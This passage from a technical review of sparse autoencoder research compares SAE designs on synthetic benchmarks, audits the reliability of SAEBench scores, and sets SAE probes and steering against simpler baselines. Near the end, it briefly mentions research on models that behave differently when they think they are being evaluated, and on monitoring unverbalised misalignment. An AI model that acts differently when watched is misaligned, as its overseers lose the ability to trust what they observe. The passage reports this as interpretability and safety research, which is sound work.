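Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. They measured recovery by the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents:

| | Variance explained, L0 of 20 | Recovery, L0 of 20 | Variance explained, L0 of 100 | Recovery, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
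| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka SAEs rank last here, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked them first on the same benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so its lead here does not contradict their results.

The two studies scored and trained their SAEs differently. Korznikov and colleagues' score lets several features share one latent, and they kept the training settings from their own synthetic test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned some settings for the benchmark and gave Matryoshka SAEs a separate auxiliary loss at each level, which reduced the number of dead latents. No experiment has tested which difference matters, so neither ranking is a safe guide to choosing a design.

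The table also gives some evidence against the claim that reconstruction is uninformative. Designs that explained more variance recovered features better, with one near-tie out of order. But the percentage of variance explained overstates how well features were recovered, since the average similarity was only 0.32 when 80 percent of the variance was explained.

### Neither recovery nor merging

In many toy models of nested features, the SAE either recovers the features or merges a parent and child into one latent. Plascencia found near-perfect reconstructions without recovery while trying to map where each outcome occurs. The synthetic data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs, and the experiment varied the share of pairs in which one feature required the other. Recovery counted as full only if every feature had its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95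 between the two.

In the 200 main runs, only 0.42 percent of individual features had such a match, and no run merged a pair, even when every pair was nested. Training for twice as long at the most promising setting changed almost nothing. Plascencia then used a faster training method to cover all 165 planned settings in 3,300 further runs, and again there were no recoveries or mergers. A third of those runs had only 128 latents, too few to recover everything.

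The penalties may have been too weak. At most about 8 features were present on an average input, but between 75 and 123 latents were active, counting even very faint activations. That many latents can reconstruct almost any activation in 64 dimensions, whatever the latents' directions. The heaviest L1 penalty in the experiment would shrink a lone activation by only 0.01, while true strengths ranged from 1 to 2. Alignment was best at a somewhat lighter penalty, so one heavier than those tested might not help, but the experiment did not check this. It also covered only L1-trained SAEs.

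### Does failure on synthetic data count against SAEs?

Lamsiyah and colleagues acknowledge that results on synthetic data do not establish how SAEs behave on language. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their synthetic data favour SAEs, because every activation really is a sparse sum of fixed directions. They think an SAE that fails on such data is unlikely to succeed on a language model, where features may also form curves or combine in ways nobody has thought to simulate.

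The reply is only partly convincing. Synthetic data are sure to have the form of representation that SAEs assume, but the designer still has to guess how many features there are, how much they overlap and how often they occur together. These guesses can make the task harder than the real one. For example, most synthetic tests scatter features at random, whereas a trained network might arrange them to reduce interference. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data could only be harder for SAEs, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added correlations and hierarchy in a less crowded space and got much better recovery.

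Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, show that recovery can depend heavily on how the data is scaled. They generated data from 16 directions in eight dimensions and trained SAEs on two versions containing the same information, one of which stretched some dimensions up to 100 times as much as others. When the features were sparse sums before the stretching, SAEs scored 0.84 on recovery with the unstretched version and 0.50 with the stretched one. When the features were sparse sums after the stretching, the scores were 0.48 and 0.84, respectively. Nobody knows which scaling is right for a language model.

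Proofs of recovery don't establish how many true features dictionaries recover in general, because their conditions can be very restrictive. Dorrell cites a proof that requires the features to be extremely sparse and no two of them to have a positive dot product. At most 1,536 directions in 768 dimensions can meet the second condition, which is fewer than a tenth of the number of features in SynthSAEBench.

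Synthetic tests are strong evidence that explained variance doesn't establish recovery, since one clear counterexample is enough. They are much weaker evidence about what share of a language model's features an SAE finds. Claims about particular designs also need evidence from language models. There is some for matching pursuit's weakness but none for TopK's advantage. On Gemma, Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random TopK SAEs stayed competitive with fully trained ones, as did partly random SAEs of other designs. That comparison relied on benchmark scores, which Chanin has since audited using SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench.

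## Do benchmark scores predict which dictionaries are useful?

Many of the scores researchers use to compare SAE designs come from *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced and ran on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. SAEs with a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably score better on the other tests. These results don't establish whether the other scores deserve more trust, or whether a high-scoring SAE beats methods that don't use SAEs.

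### The eight tests

| Test | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The language model still predicts text well from the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Written descriptions predict where latents fire |
| Sparse probing | One or a few latents are enough to detect a labelled concept |
| Absorption (reversed) | First-letter latents rarely miss their own examples |
| RAVEL | Editing latents changes one fact about a city or person and leaves others alone |
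| Unlearning | Suppressing a few latents removes hazardous biology knowledge but little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing one class's latents harms only that class's classifier |

Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE on 500 million tokens, using the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. On Gemma, at a width of 65,000 and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best sparsity–fidelity frontier and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of the seven designs. But Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests at an L0 between 40 and 200. Wider dictionaries generally scored better on loss recovered and interpretability, but most designs scored worse on absorption and SCR as they got wider, with Matryoshka SAEs the main exception.

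These rankings vary with the model, the metric and the sparsity level. The Matryoshka lead on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because a model that small represents concepts such as professions only weakly. ReLU SAEs had the worst frontier but did best on single-latent probing once L0 exceeded 200. Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the scores into a single number, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

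### How SCR and TPP work

SCR automates the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender from a profession classifier:

1. Train a biased classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses only.
2. Train a probe for gender and find the $N$ latents that contribute most to it.
3. Set those latents to zero and measure how well the biased classifier identifies professions in a balanced set.
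4. Divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}} .$$

Here $A_{\text{biased}}$ and $A_{\text{ablated}}$ are the classifier's accuracy before and after the edit, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. The manual edit by Marks and colleagues would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

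TPP doesn't need two correlated labels, so it works with any set of classes, such as five professions:

1. Train a separate probe for each class.
2. For one class, find the $N$ latents that contribute most to its probe and set them to zero.
3. Measure how far the accuracy of every probe falls.
4. Repeat for each class. Average the falls for the targeted probes, and subtract the average fall for the others.

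If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average, that class contributes 0.18 to the score. A dictionary that spreads a concept over many latents scores poorly on both tests, because the remaining latents still represent the concept.

### Does the same SAE get the same score twice?

In May 2026, Chanin audited six evaluations: SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability, sparse probing and sae-probes, the version of sparse probing with 113 datasets. He ran each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents. Since the SAE stayed the same, any change in its score was noise:

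| Evaluation | Mean score | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

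The last column applies to researchers who run an evaluation once on each of two SAEs. If a single score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two scores has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, a 95 percent test requires a difference of about

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s .$$

For TPP with 50 latents, $s$ is 0.021. If one SAE scored 0.094, another would have to score about 0.177 for the difference to be meaningful.

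### Do scores rise as an SAE trains?

Chanin followed four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, through 1.5 billion tokens of training. Both TPP and SCR scores fell over training for all four SAEs when the metrics were computed by removing 50 or more latents. At SCR's standard setting of 10 latents, the score fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

A test may be sound even if its scores fall during training. If training splits a concept among more specific latents, removing a fixed number of them has less effect, and the dictionary may really have become less convenient for this kind of edit. Chanin still treats the decline as a clear failure of the test, because at face value it would mean that training makes SAEs worse.

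Researchers who develop SAEs usually compare small variations on one design, so Chanin also trained four closely related Matryoshka SAEs from three seeds each. Of 34 scores, only seven separated the variants better than chance: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. On several others, including SCR with 10 latents, a different variant scored best for each seed. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the four similar ones.

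### Do scores track a known dictionary?

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and built versions of the probing, SCR and TPP tasks from those features. He then computed the rank correlation between each score and the MCC:

| Test | Fewer latents | More latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one feature (1 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
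| SCR (10 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| TPP on features probably missing from the dictionary (10 or 500 latents) | 0.42 | 0.71 |

SCR seems reasonable at its standard setting, which removes 10 latents, although a perfect dictionary, with the exact true directions and activations, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs in Chanin's test. This may be because a perfect dictionary represents each feature with a single latent, so most of the 10 latents that SCR removes belong to other features, some of which the classifier may need. When SCR removed 50 or more latents, better dictionaries tended to score lower.

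SCR's correlation also ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when Chanin changed how often the synthetic features occur or how much their strengths vary. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, so part of the range may be due to chance.

TPP tracked quality better on features that the dictionaries probably lacked than on features they could represent. A test of the dictionary should do the opposite. Karvonen and colleagues had already found that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised Pythia-1B got higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the real model. They warned against reading much into this because the probes on the random model were less accurate to begin with.

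Sparse probing did best overall, but its scores can be so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish between SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99 percent accuracy, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### What the surviving scores miss

Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP. He recommends reporting measures of reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's disentanglement score. Another of his experiments exposes a gap in that list. He took a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder directions, so that every latent fired on the right inputs but added some other latent's direction. He also built a random SAE with the same L0, which gives a null value for each test:

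| Evaluation | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Scores for probing and automated interpretability, which use only the encoder, barely changed. Shuffling the decoder did affect SCR and TPP, so dropping them leaves RAVEL as the only recommended score, apart from reconstruction, that depends on the decoder. RAVEL's score also fell, but the drop is hard to interpret because SAEBench discards the reconstruction error in the RAVEL test. The shuffled decoder therefore replaces the whole activation with something unrelated, which may be enough to explain the low score.

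### Probing against ordinary classifiers

The datasets in sae-probes, the most reliable of the probing scores, come from a study in which SAEs mostly did worse than the baselines. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE latents help detect 113 concepts in the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The tasks included telling whether a headline made the front page and whether an athlete plays basketball. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard methods applied directly to the activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network.

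"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" evaluates probing methods by simulating a practitioner who tries every method on a task, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then measures it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, this practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. Average test performance was slightly worse than it would have been without SAE probes as an option.

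Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful latents is less able to fit noise. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of these settings.

SAE probes also often generalised worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On French translations, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase.

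The SAE probes' apparent advantage depended heavily on the baseline. When every method used only the last token of each text, SAE probes won on 2.2 percent of datasets. When they could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6 percent. That share fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines could also combine information from all tokens. As Lamsiyah and colleagues note, another study found an advantage for SAE classifiers on Gemma by comparing them with last-token baselines, although differences in data and method may also explain its result.

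Kantamneni and colleagues also tested directly whether a better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction leads to better probes. They compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, a period of large gains in reconstruction. Probes trained on newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

This result shows that a higher sae-probes score is not a reason to choose an SAE over logistic regression when labels are available, but it does not show that the latents are wrong. An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can make information easier to find but cannot contain information that the baseline lacks. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might help only a little.

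### Steering against prompts and simple directions

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods for detecting concepts and steering a model towards them. It used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 chat models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, which should have favoured the SAEs. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 synthetic examples, which cost less than one cent in total.

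For steering, a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The final score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the result zero. A method therefore gains nothing by forcing the Golden Gate Bridge into every sentence if the answer no longer makes sense.

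Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by finetuning. SAEs also did worse than difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it and uses the result as a direction. Difference in means was also among the best methods for detecting concepts, and SAEs were again not competitive.

The SAEs scored poorly partly because of which latents were chosen. Arad and colleagues raised the average steering score considerably by dropping latents that had little effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled latents with a supervised procedure and came close to the score of LoRA, a parameter-efficient form of finetuning. They describe this as a partial rebuttal. The result suggests that the dictionaries contained better steering directions than those used in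 AxBench. However, prompting still outperformed finetuning in the original benchmark, and requiring supervision removes part of the appeal of SAEs.

A similar gap appears when researchers try to control which language Llama 3.1 8B writes in. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that difference in means scored 84.5 on the activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two scores come from different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference.

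Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results in 2025. According to Chanin, these results came from a safety-related probing task and agreed with both sets of findings. The team then announced that it would make SAE research a lower priority.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

All these comparisons start with a concept chosen in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in a position paper on discovering unknown concepts that SAEs have the least to offer in this case. For example, a researcher who wants to detect basketball players can label examples or write a prompt. An SAE is more useful for finding out what makes readers click on a headline, because it can supply a list of candidate concepts when the researcher doesn't yet have one to label.

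The paper gives two main cases. In the first, researchers train SAEs on representations of headlines or congressional speeches, then look for latents that predict engagement or the speaker's party. The dictionaries include latents for protests, economic inequality and complaints that Congress has failed to act. In the second, a 2025 study of the "biology" of language models, researchers examined what concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or after it has written the first line of a poem. They used transcoders, which predict the output of one layer from an earlier one instead of reconstructing the same activations, so the study is indirect evidence for SAEs.

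Some faults that hurt a detector matter less for discovery. A latent that fails to activate on a fifth of its concept's examples may still suggest the right hypothesis, which researchers can then test on new text by other means. Missing latents are a more serious problem, because a concept with no latent of its own may never appear on the list, and the user gets no sign that it is absent.

Claims that SAEs discover something new also need baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to look for faults in two datasets. One latent revealed that ChatGPT's texts in a collection of human and machine writing were more likely to end with a full stop. Another fired on ungrammatical-looking sentences that a standard grammar dataset labelled as correct. The majority vote of three language models differed from about 25 percent of the labels they checked. Logistic regression also led to both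 findings.

The SAE still had two advantages over logistic regression. Its single latent matched the language models' vote considerably more often on sentences whose labels appeared to be wrong. An SAE can also separate several properties that predict a label, whereas an ordinary classifier gives one direction for the whole label.

SAEBench is little help in choosing a dictionary for finding concepts that a researcher had not thought to look for. Its supervised tests all start from known concepts. Its reconstruction and automated interpretability tests do not, but they don't measure how often a dictionary contains such unanticipated concepts.

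### What laboratories have done

Google DeepMind reduced its research on SAEs but kept releasing them. In 2025 it published Gemma Scope 2, a collection that, according to Chanin, includes Matryoshka SAEs. That December, members of its interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems directly. Neel Nanda said in a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the team had spent most of 2024 on SAEs. In a separate project, on models that behave differently when they think someone is evaluating them, the successful method was to subtract the activations on one prompt from those on another.

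Anthropic has continued to develop SAEs alongside newer tools. In May 2026, its *Natural Language Autoencoders* said Anthropic's researchers had learned a great deal from SAEs but that the outputs "don't speak for themselves", and introduced a method that turns activations into text. In June, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme introduced turn-averaged SAEs and called SAEs a valuable tool. In October, Anthropic described an improved version of its Jacobian lens, which uses a linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model represents, without an SAE.

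In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of decomposing models completely into interpretable parts. The team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. One priority is to monitor for misalignment that a model does not put into words. The probing results favour a simple classifier for this when researchers already know the kind of misbehaviour and have examples of it. Another priority is to find the causes of unwanted behaviour after it occurs. SAEs are more useful here because investigators may not know in advance which concept to look for.
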